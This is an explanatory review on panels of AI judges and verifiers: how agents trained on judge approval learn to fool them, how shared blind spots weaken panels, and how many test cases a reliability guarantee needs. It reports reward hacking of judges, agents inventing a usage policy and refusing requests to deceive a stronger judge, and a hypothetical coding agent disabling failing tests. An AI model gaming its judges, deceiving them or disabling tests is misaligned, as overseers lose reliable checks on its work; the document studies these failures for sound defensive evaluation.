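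The theorem also shows that, on average, the chosen candidate is at most 2√(2v ln K) worse than the best one available. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the actual loss was never more than 12% of this bound. When five real judges chose among 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the plain average of their scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although one was available for about 37%. Panels of five still picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overstated quality less. None of the five other ways of combining or choosing scores clearly beat the plain average. The agent solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so these differences may not carry over to better agents.

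An adaptive version of the theorem lets each new candidate depend on all the earlier candidates and scores. The bound is the same, but it assumes that at every step, given everything so far, the panel's error on the next candidate still averages zero and is no more prone to large values than before. An agent that notices that the panel overrates long answers and writes a longer one breaks this condition, because the expected error on its next answer is now positive. Afrin and Shihab say the result doesn't cover training in which the agent keeps changing and the condition can fail.

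### Training on one verifier's verdicts

Developers train agents on verdicts because approval usually goes along with correctness. The trouble begins when approval rises and correctness falls, which is one form of *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the exact condition for a verifier that never rejects correct work. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so that a share p(1 − q) of all outputs is correct. While p rises, correctness falls whenever

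p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

For example, if the panel's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%. Someone who watches only the reward sees steady progress. The problem can also compound, because as wrong outputs earn a larger share of the reward, they have more influence on the next update.

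Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, measured how far such training raises a verifier's miss rate. Small models learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The judges saw no reference answers, and Wang set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. These are four of the judges that trained the smaller model, which had half a billion parameters:

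| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate late in training | Agent's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 33%, 2% |

The judges hadn't changed, but the agent had learned to write wrong solutions that they accepted. Most of these were fluent and looked ordinary. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, a larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller model's didn't detectably improve. The judges therefore explain the smaller model's decline under the weaker ones, but not its failure to improve.

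Higher individual miss rates can make a panel unreliable even if its members' misses stay independent. Five independent verifiers that each miss 16% of bad outputs jointly miss about 0.01%. If training raised each verifier's miss rate to 47%, they would jointly miss 2.3%, and at 86% they would jointly miss 47%.

A low miss rate before training doesn't protect against an agent that can learn to trigger the misses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that whether the agent can learn to do this matters more than how often a verifier errs. In one of those studies, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right, although a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python". After training,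 the agent was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The agent didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. This suggests that a panel could help, because a trick that fools one verifier but not the others would earn little reward.

Errors that an agent can reuse on many tasks are especially dangerous. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the correct one. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at an average of 16.0%, although the runs varied widely. The verifier's error rate was the same in both cases, but every problem reinforced the shared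 wrong answer, whereas a wrong answer accepted on only one problem was discouraged by the other 63.

### Training on a panel's verdicts

Researchers first tried panels as a defence with reward models, which give an answer a numerical score that predicts how people would rate it. In *Helping or Herding*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined several reward models, both to train a language model and to choose among its answers. The combinations did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) than when they differed only in the final stage. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every combination because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically: combining many reward models removes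 their independent errors, but training then converges on whatever bias they share.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same pattern with language models as judges. They rewarded a model for solutions to grade-school mathematics problems according to how likely a judge was to say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model judged its own work, accuracy initially rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as training with the true answers. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with repeated answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

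They then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model in training and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the panel's reward rose. The model had again found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted. The panel wasn't fully separate from the model, but the three outside judges didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems did prevent it in a single-judge run, and 1% was enough to keep accuracy nearly stable.

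*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that training an agent can lead a panel to accept more of its wrong answers, even when the judges must be unanimous. A Qwen model trained on its own verdicts until it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou then gave answers from before and after the training to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three did. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before the training and 55% of those from after it. Training directly on the panel's verdicts didn't solve the problem either.

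Correlation between the judges' errors explains only a small part of this. In that run, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they had erred independently at the same individual miss rates. Most of the failure came from the high miss rates, which training had raised for all three judges, even though the Llama and Gemma judges were not used in it.

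Zhou proves that no ordinary voting rule can avoid this if all the judges respond to one shared signal, such as how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra approval never turns an acceptance into a rejection. This includes panels that use majority, unanimity or weighted votes with positive weights. The proof doesn't cover a verifier that responds to a different signal. The size of the problem also depends on the agent's accuracy, which Zhou had kept low by telling it to answer without working through the steps. When the agent reasoned first and was right most of the time, the judge's approval rate exceeded the agent's accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points, because there were fewer wrong answers for the judge to approve.

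Panels can also pass wrongful rejections on to the agent. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), two models learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and an abstention half a point. Five judges voted by majority, with thresholds strict enough that the panel accepted only 35% of the untrained models' answers. The panel told right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did.

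The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the models answered correctly. The panel rejected 11 of these answers from the first model and 10 from the second, because the judges had the same doubts. After training, the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known that were not in the training questions. Strictness alone would have caused some of these refusals. Models trained with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, and that abstained about as often as models trained by single judges, refused to name 19% and 50%. Yue and Vance tested the cause by copying one judge's rejections and changing only the 12 verdicts by hand. The second model then refused to name 31% of the capitals if all 12 answers were accepted and 97% if all were rejected.

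In the same experiments, misses spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. But rewards for a *form* of answer did spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, answers to new questions also became longer in all eight runs. This fits the other results, since a stock phrase or a confident style, unlike a particular wrong answer, can win approval on any task.

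### Verifiers kept out of training

One way to detect that an agent is exploiting its verifiers is to check its answers with other verifiers that play no part in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A single verifier graded the agent's answers against a list of criteria and supplied the reward, while a separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers.

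At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A separate medical benchmark confirmed the problem with the weaker verifier, as the agent trained on it improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

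The panel had its own blind spot because it used the same criteria as the training verifier. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who followed the criteria preferred the trained agent's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained agent's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

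A held-out verifier can reveal less if it shares the panel's blind spots. In the running example, a sixth verifier with independent misses would catch 80% of the bad outputs that the first five had all approved. If it had the same 5% blind spot as the others, it would catch only about 0.2% of them. Real models fall between these two cases. Wang gave a held-out Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the two larger ones raised its miss rate by 7% to 36% of the distance to 100%, though some of these answers were correct and the answer checker had misread them.

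In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on verdicts from small judges and held out a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, for evaluation. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the stronger judge's scores fell while the training reward rose, which revealed the problem. When the small judges did reason first, the held-out check failed completely, because the agents also earned very high scores from the stronger judge by deceiving it. The agents refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and added an assessment that praised the refusal.

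The small judges had learned from examples and reasoning supplied by the stronger judge, so the stronger judge was not fully independent of them. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark. A small Llama model that used the trick beat the benchmark's reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Tests on ordinary answers had not predicted any of this. After their own training, the judges that reasoned and those that didn't differed much less on such tests than the agents they were used to train differed from each other.

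A check that relies on something other than a model's opinion is harder to fool. Zhou's evidence came from an answer key that no judge saw and that wasn't used in training. Such a key is often unavailable, and the panel's scores can't replace it, because they look the same whether or not the judges share an error.

Hiding the verdicts from the agent also helps, as does giving it less detail about them. In the running example with independent misses, suppose the agent can change the part of its output that one verifier objects to without affecting the other verdicts. If it learns only whether the whole panel approved, a bad output takes about 3,125 tries on average to pass. If it sees each verifier's verdict, it can get past them one at a time, in about five tries each, or about 25 in total. But hiding verdicts from the agent doesn't prevent adaptation if its operator still uses them for selection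 or training.

The same applies to held-out verifiers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with one judge that withheld the reward from solutions that cheated. In a separate diagnosis, other judges looked for gaps in the tests that solutions had exploited. These diagnostic judges stay outside the training only as long as nobody acts on their findings. If developers use a held-out verifier to decide when to stop training, which version to release or which tasks to drop, they are selecting for its approval, and its miss rate on the result will be higher than on ordinary outputs. Reusing a fixed set of test cases causes the same problem.

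## How many test cases a guarantee needs

Anyone who relies on a panel needs two kinds of evidence. Testing the panel on known-bad cases shows how often it misses them, and running it on a sample of the agent's outputs shows how often the agent misbehaves. Both require calculating how many cases it takes to rule out a rare event.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose an evaluator runs the panel on n known-bad cases, independent draws from the source of outputs to which the guarantee will apply, and the panel catches them all. If the panel's true miss rate is b, the chance of this clean result is (1 − b)ⁿ. The evaluator can rule out, with confidence 1 − δ, any b for which this chance is below δ. What remains is

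b ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

When n is large, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so after n cases without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is the "rule of three." Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Showing that a failure rate is below a modest target takes few test cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a learned control policy fails at most 5% of the time. But the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the target rate. In the running example, five verifiers with independent misses have a joint miss rate of 0.032%. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than this takes about 9,400 known-bad cases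 with no joint misses.

Even a panel that meets the target will often fail this test. If its joint miss rate is exactly 0.032%, it has only a 5% chance of completing 9,400 cases without a joint miss. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.0024%, a thirteenth of the limit. The evaluator can plan a longer test that allows some joint misses, with about 14,800 cases if one is allowed and about 19,700 if two are.

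### What independence would save

Measuring a single verifier takes far fewer cases. To estimate a miss rate m to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / h²

For a 20% miss rate and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives about 680 cases, and all five verifiers can use the same ones. The evaluator can multiply the five miss rates to get the joint miss rate only if the verifiers' misses are independent. In that case, if each miss rate is between 17% and 23%, the joint miss rate is between 0.014% and 0.064%, so 680 cases determine it to within a factor of about two.

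Measuring the verifiers one by one saves more test cases as the panel grows. Each extra verifier divides the predicted joint miss rate by five, so a direct test of the panel needs five times as many cases, while individual measurement still takes about 680.

| Verifiers, all of which must approve | Joint miss rate if misses are independent | Known-bad cases to show this directly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 370 |
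| 5 | 0.032% | 9,400 |
| 7 | 0.0013% | 234,000 |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 5.9 million |

The small test gives some protection against shared errors, because the evaluator can also count joint misses in it. A 5% blind spot would cause about 34 joint misses in 680 cases, which would be obvious. But if the joint miss rate were 0.1%, three times what independence predicts, about half of such tests would contain no joint misses.

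Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turned this difficulty into a general argument. They worked at NASA and were concerned with software that may need a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a flight of a few hours. Nobody can test a program for long enough to show this, so engineers hoped to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. With Eᵢ for a failure of program i, the system's failure probability is

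P(system fails) = P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃)

If failures are independent and each program fails on one input in a million, the system's failure probability is about three in a trillion. An evaluator could then establish a tiny failure probability with a feasible test. Without independence, the evaluator has to measure how often programs fail together. The probability that any given pair fails together can't exceed the system's failure probability, so in a very reliable system it is at least as hard to measure as the system's own failures. Justifying the independence assumption therefore takes as long a test as the one it was supposed to replace.

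Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger with programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, the rate of joint failures would be about 3 in 10 billion per hour. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million per hour, an engineer who tested the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the programs fail independently. The system would then be over 300 times less reliable than the engineer believed. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that independence fails at rates high enough to observe, but showing that it holds at lower rates requires extrapolation.

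Running enough tests is easier for an AI panel than for flight software, because operators mostly want less extreme guarantees and can run thousands of checks at once instead of waiting for years of flight time. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes feasible when a system handles few inputs and each test is quick. For a system that takes one input a month, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They add that someone must also determine whether each answer was right. For a panel, this is likely to be the main expense. If a person needs an hour to establish that an output is bad, 9,400 known-bad cases take about five years of full-time work.

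### Catching rare misconduct

Suppose a coding agent sometimes disables a failing test instead of fixing the bug. It does this in a share p of its outputs, and the panel flags a share s of the outputs in which it does. Each output that the panel checks then has probability ps of exposing the misconduct, and the chance that n outputs expose nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below a, the operator needs about

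n = ln(1/a) / (ps)

The table applies the formula to misconduct in one output in 1,000, with a 5% chance of failing to catch it. The last column shows how many good outputs the verifiers would wrongly flag along the way.

| Rule | Share of misconduct flagged (s) | Outputs to check | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 80% | 3,700 | 187 |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 3,200 | 4 |
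| Any of five can reject | 99.97% | 3,000 | 678 |

The panel's quality makes little difference to the number of outputs needed. Going from one verifier to the strictest panel reduces that number by only a fifth, because most of the outputs are needed just for misconduct to occur. The agent has to produce about 3,000 outputs before it is 95% likely to have misbehaved at all.

If people can investigate each flag and recognise the false alarms, the numbers in the table stand. If they can't judge the outputs themselves, they can only compare the number of flags with the number that false alarms alone would produce. With f for the panel's false-alarm rate, the share of outputs it flags is

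f + (s − f)p

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) uses this formula to convert a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on how often an imperfect judge may flag it. Under majority rule in the running example, f is 0.12%, so the panel flags 0.12% of outputs from an agent that never misbehaves and 0.21% from one that misbehaves in 0.1% of its outputs. To tell the two apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way, the operator has to check about 20,000 outputs, six times as many as before, and clear the agent if the panel flags 31 or fewer.

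Veterinarians face the same problem when they try to show that a disease is rare in a herd using a test that sometimes gives false positives. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that also sets a maximum number of positive results. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns that investigators who overestimate the false-positive rate will set this maximum too high and may wrongly declare a region free of disease. In the panel example, if the true false-alarm rate were half of what the operator assumed, an agent that misbehaves in 0.1% of its outputs would pass the 20,000-output test about 59% of the time.

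So the operator also needs enough known-good outputs to measure the false-alarm rate, f. When misconduct is rare, an error in s matters little because the formula multiplies it by p, while an error in f counts almost in full. If the operator measures f on 10,000 known-good outputs, the uncertainty in f is about as large as the random variation in the 20,000 checked outputs. Feng and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and tighten the limit to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. They also prove that if the judge isn't accurate enough, using its verdicts this way can be worse than using the human labels alone.

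If s is zero, the chance of catching nothing is 1 however large n is. If the panel also raises false alarms, it is useless when s equals f, because it flags good and bad outputs equally often. s can be zero for one kind of misconduct even when the average detection rate is high. Under majority rule, a panel with a 5% blind spot still flags 92% of all bad outputs, but s is zero if the agent's misconduct falls inside the blind spot. An agent that searches for outputs the panel approves will also lower s.

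### What a clean result is worth

Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, run into the same arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would get through a benchmark without producing any:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
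|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The AdvBench benchmark has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a test needs 2,995 prompts to reduce the chance of a falsely clean result to 5%. These figures assume that the scoring catches every harmful answer. If the verifier missed 20% of them, the chance of a falsely clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts would rise from 59% to 66%.

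According to Kaur, a clean result on 520 prompts supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate and is strong evidence against a rate of 1%. But it does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, because it shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 0.77. The evidence an operator needs also depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, Kaur calculates that justifying release would take 9,204 clean prompts.

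An evaluator can reduce the number of runs needed by putting the agent in situations where it is more likely to misbehave, because n falls as p rises in the formula for rare misconduct. If the agent misbehaves in 10% of such situations, a majority panel needs about 32 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. Kaur attaches two conditions. First, the evaluator has to measure how often the situations provoke misconduct, both in a model known to be capable of it and in an acceptable model. Second, when a tester adapts each prompt to the previous answer, the whole series counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts.

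### Stopping early or carrying on

These calculations require the evaluator to fix the number of cases in advance and not extend the test after a bad result. Suppose an evaluator plans to pass a panel if it has no joint misses in 9,400 cases, but to extend the test to 14,800 cases if there is one and to 19,700 if there are two. Each test would be valid if it were the only one planned. But if the panel's joint miss rate were exactly at the limit, the three together would pass it 9.4% of the time instead of 5%.

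Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Sadhuka and colleagues use one to monitor an agent while it works. A verifier scores each step, and after step t the method computes

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far if the run will fail) / (probability of the same scores if it will succeed)

Mₜ can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with 1, never borrows, and bets that the run will fail. If the run is going to succeed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds however long the run lasts and however often someone checks Mₜ.

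Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from labelled runs, and the inequality then no longer guarantees anything. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to set the threshold. For each successful run, they record the highest value that Mₜ reached. They then choose a threshold that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs would ever cross. This requires at least

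n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

successful runs, which is the zero-failure bound solved for n. If α and δ are both 5%, it gives 59. When the operator uses the method to control misses instead, n is the number of failed runs: 59 for a 5% miss rate, but 9,400 for 0.032%. Sequential monitoring saves steps during a run without reducing the number of known-bad cases.

In one question-answering test with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Acting on the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones, over the 40% limit. On a mathematics benchmark, ending unpromising runs early preserved 86% of the agent's accuracy while using 84% of the text it would have generated otherwise.

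### When the verifier reports its confidence

Some verifiers report a probability that an output is good. An operator might accept only outputs with a reported probability of 99.9%. This makes sense if the verifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 999 in 1,000 such outputs are good. *The Verification Tax* (Jason Wang, 2026) proves that calibration becomes harder to check, relative to the error rate, as errors become rarer.

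Let ε be the error rate. Telling a calibrated verifier from one whose confidence is off by δ takes on the order of ε/δ² labelled cases. If δ is as large as ε, this comes to 1/ε, or around 1,000 cases at an error rate of 0.1%. With far fewer cases, the sample will probably contain no errors, so no method can detect the miscalibration.

Measuring the average gap between confidence and accuracy is harder than detecting that one exists. The gap can differ from one confidence level to another, so the evaluator has to estimate it separately for many levels. With L for the fastest rate at which the gap can change between levels, the best achievable error is about

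(Lε / m)^(1/3)

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor in the lower bound. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many cases. To measure the gap to within half the error rate when L is 1, an evaluator needs on the order of 8/ε² cases. That is 80,000 at an error rate of 1% and 8 million at 0.1%, so a verifier that makes a tenth as many errors takes 100 times as many cases to check to the same relative precision.

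*The Verification Tax* also shows that if the evaluator can choose which confidence levels to test, the best achievable error falls to about √(ε/m), which doesn't depend on L. For 14,000 cases at an error rate of 0.1%, the earlier formula gives 0.4 percentage points and this one gives 0.03. The results assume that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and they describe worst cases, so a particular verifier may be easier to check.

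### Using the same cases again

Known-bad cases are expensive, so operators want to reuse them each time they change a verifier's instructions or model. How much this reuse weakens the guarantee depends on whether they chose the verifier versions before seeing any results.

If k versions are chosen in advance, testing them all on the same cases requires relatively few extra cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a rate measured on n cases is off by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2nτ²). The chance that any of the k rates is off by that much is at most k times this bound, so the number of cases needed grows only logarithmically with k. By this cautious bound, measuring one rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,050 cases, and measuring 1,000 rates at once takes about 5,900.

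Test scores can overstate a panel's accuracy when earlier results on the same cases have influenced its design. Suppose 1,000 verifiers approve or flag at random on 1,000 labelled cases, half of them bad. Each verifier will score close to 50%, with small differences due to chance. If an operator reverses the verdicts of every verifier that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the panel will be right on about 79% of those same cases, but on new cases it will be right only half the time. The operator adapted the panel only once, but the vote combined the small chance advantages of all 1,000 verifiers.

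In machine-learning competitions, entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a final evaluation on unused data often shows that entrants had fitted their models to the test set. If the evaluator reports exact scores, the number of test cases needed for k adaptive questions can grow in proportion to k, which is no better than collecting a fresh set for each question.

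Their remedy is to add random noise to every reported score. The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the operator learns about the panel's general performance but little about the particular test set. With an efficient method of this kind, the number of cases needed grows with about the square root of k. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 100 questions to 10,000 multiplies the number of cases by about 10 instead of 100. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, explain that no efficient general method can answer many more than about n² adaptive questions with n cases. Slower methods can answer many more if the range of possible cases is limited. These limits assume an operator who is trying to produce misleading scores. Ordinary developers will usually distort the scores less, though an automated search that optimises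 the test score may distort them nearly as much.

Releasing less information also helps. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing test cases is safer when a short description can capture everything the analyst has learned from them. Suppose a developer submits up to 20 versions of a panel, and the evaluator answers only "fail" until one passes. Because every answer before the first pass is the same, the developer's choices can follow only one path, so the evaluator can treat the versions as 20 fixed ones and allow each a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. Showing a joint miss rate of at most 0.032% then takes about 18,700 cases, twice as many as for a single version. If the evaluator also reveals which cases the panel missed, the developer can fix exactly those, and the calculation no longer applies.

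### Clustered and unrepresentative cases

Evaluators often produce test cases in bulk by varying a template, and cases from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of cases by

1 + (c − 1)ρ

where c is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation within a template. This is the formula for the effective number of verifiers, applied to cases. If 9,400 known-bad cases come from 940 templates and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 4,900 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of roughly 0.06% instead of 0.032%. Kaur treats this as an approximation. For blind spots the correlation may be much higher, because a panel that overlooks one kind of error will overlook it in every variation. At a correlation of 1, the 9,400 cases are worth only 940, and the limit is 0.32%.

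Published results don't always allow this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. As Kaur points out, the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate how often a prompt produces at least one harmful response in five, but not how often a single response, which is what a user receives, is harmful.

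A large and varied test set can still differ from the outputs the panel will face. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks. Errors planted to test a panel may likewise differ from the errors it will face in use.

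No number of test cases can remove this problem without an assumption that links the test to actual use. The simplest such assumption is that no kind of bad output is more than w times as common in use as in the test. The joint miss rate in use is then at most w times the rate on the test's source of cases, so if w is 10, a limit of 0.032% becomes 0.32%. If the agent makes a kind of error that the test left out, w is infinite and there is no limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, states such assumptions next to its results and warns that audits don't test them. Changing the assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts that a certificate covers.

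## Whether a panel can measure its own errors without an answer key

Known-bad cases are scarcest for work that people can't check, which is the work they most want panels for. But a panel can easily judge a million unlabelled outputs, and statisticians can estimate each verifier's error rates from how often the verifiers agree. These estimates work very well if the errors are independent and there are enough outputs.

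### Accuracy from agreement

Take three verifiers that are each right equally often on good and bad outputs, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Nobody knows these probabilities, but anyone can count how often two verifiers agree. Verifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

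2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that involve verifier 1 and dividing by the third leaves only p₁:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for verifier 2 and 70% for verifier 3. Taking the negative square root instead would give 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the data equally well, so the method must also assume that the verifiers are right more often than not.

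*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) shows that this solution, which earlier researchers had published for independent classifiers, fails when error rates differ between good and bad outputs. In the running example, where 10% of outputs are bad, the formula is only slightly off, giving an accuracy of 93.7% instead of the true 93.5%. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show that each verifier misses 20% of bad outputs.

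Finding the miss rate takes counts for all three verifiers together. In the running example, each verifier flags 12.5% of all outputs, any given pair both flag 6.625%, and three given verifiers all flag 5.131%. There are two groups of outputs, good and bad, each with its own flag rate x. Any two numbers are the solutions of some quadratic equation x² = sx − t. Averaging this equation over all outputs, first as it stands and then multiplied by x, gives

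0.06625 = 0.125s − t
0.05131 = 0.06625s − 0.125t

The solution is s = 0.85 and t = 0.04, so the quadratic has roots 0.8 and 0.05. The verifiers therefore flag 80% of one group and 5% of the other, and the overall flag rate of 12.5% implies that the first group makes up 10% of outputs. These estimates use only unlabelled verdicts, and the two flag rates exactly match those in the example.

### The Dawid-Skene model

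Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 for grading doctors' assessments of patient files without knowing the right answers. Their model assumes that each output has a hidden true class, here good or bad, and that each verifier has its own miss rate and false-alarm rate. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts from rough guesses, often based on majority votes, and refines them by alternating two steps.

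1. Using the current error rates, compute the probability that each output is bad, with Bayes' rule.
2. Using those probabilities as fractional labels, recompute the share of bad outputs and each verifier's error rates.

Suppose the current guesses equal the true rates in the running example, and two of three verifiers flag an output. The odds that it is bad are 1/9 × 16 × 16 × 0.2/0.95, or about 6 to 1. In the next step, this output counts as 0.86 of a bad output and 0.14 of a good one. A verifier's new miss rate is the sum of the bad fractions for the outputs it approved, divided by the sum of the bad fractions for all outputs. The procedure repeats until the numbers stop changing.

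The model fits equally well if good and bad are swapped, so the user has to say which class is which. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to language-model judges, assigns the labels by agreement with the majority vote. Two verifiers are too few even if their errors are independent, because their verdicts give only three independent frequencies and the model has five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two model classifiers and started the fit from 400 human labels.

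Multiplying the verifiers' probabilities in the first step is valid only if their errors are independent given the true class. An operator who uses the model to test a panel's reliability therefore assumes this independence, which is the property most in doubt.

Results on real judges are mixed. For Kohli's nine judges, the model was 1.3 points less accurate than a plain majority vote on the main dataset and 0.8 points more accurate on another. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger shortfall on a preference benchmark, where the model scored 55.1% and a majority vote scored 70.1%.

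### What a blind spot does to the estimates

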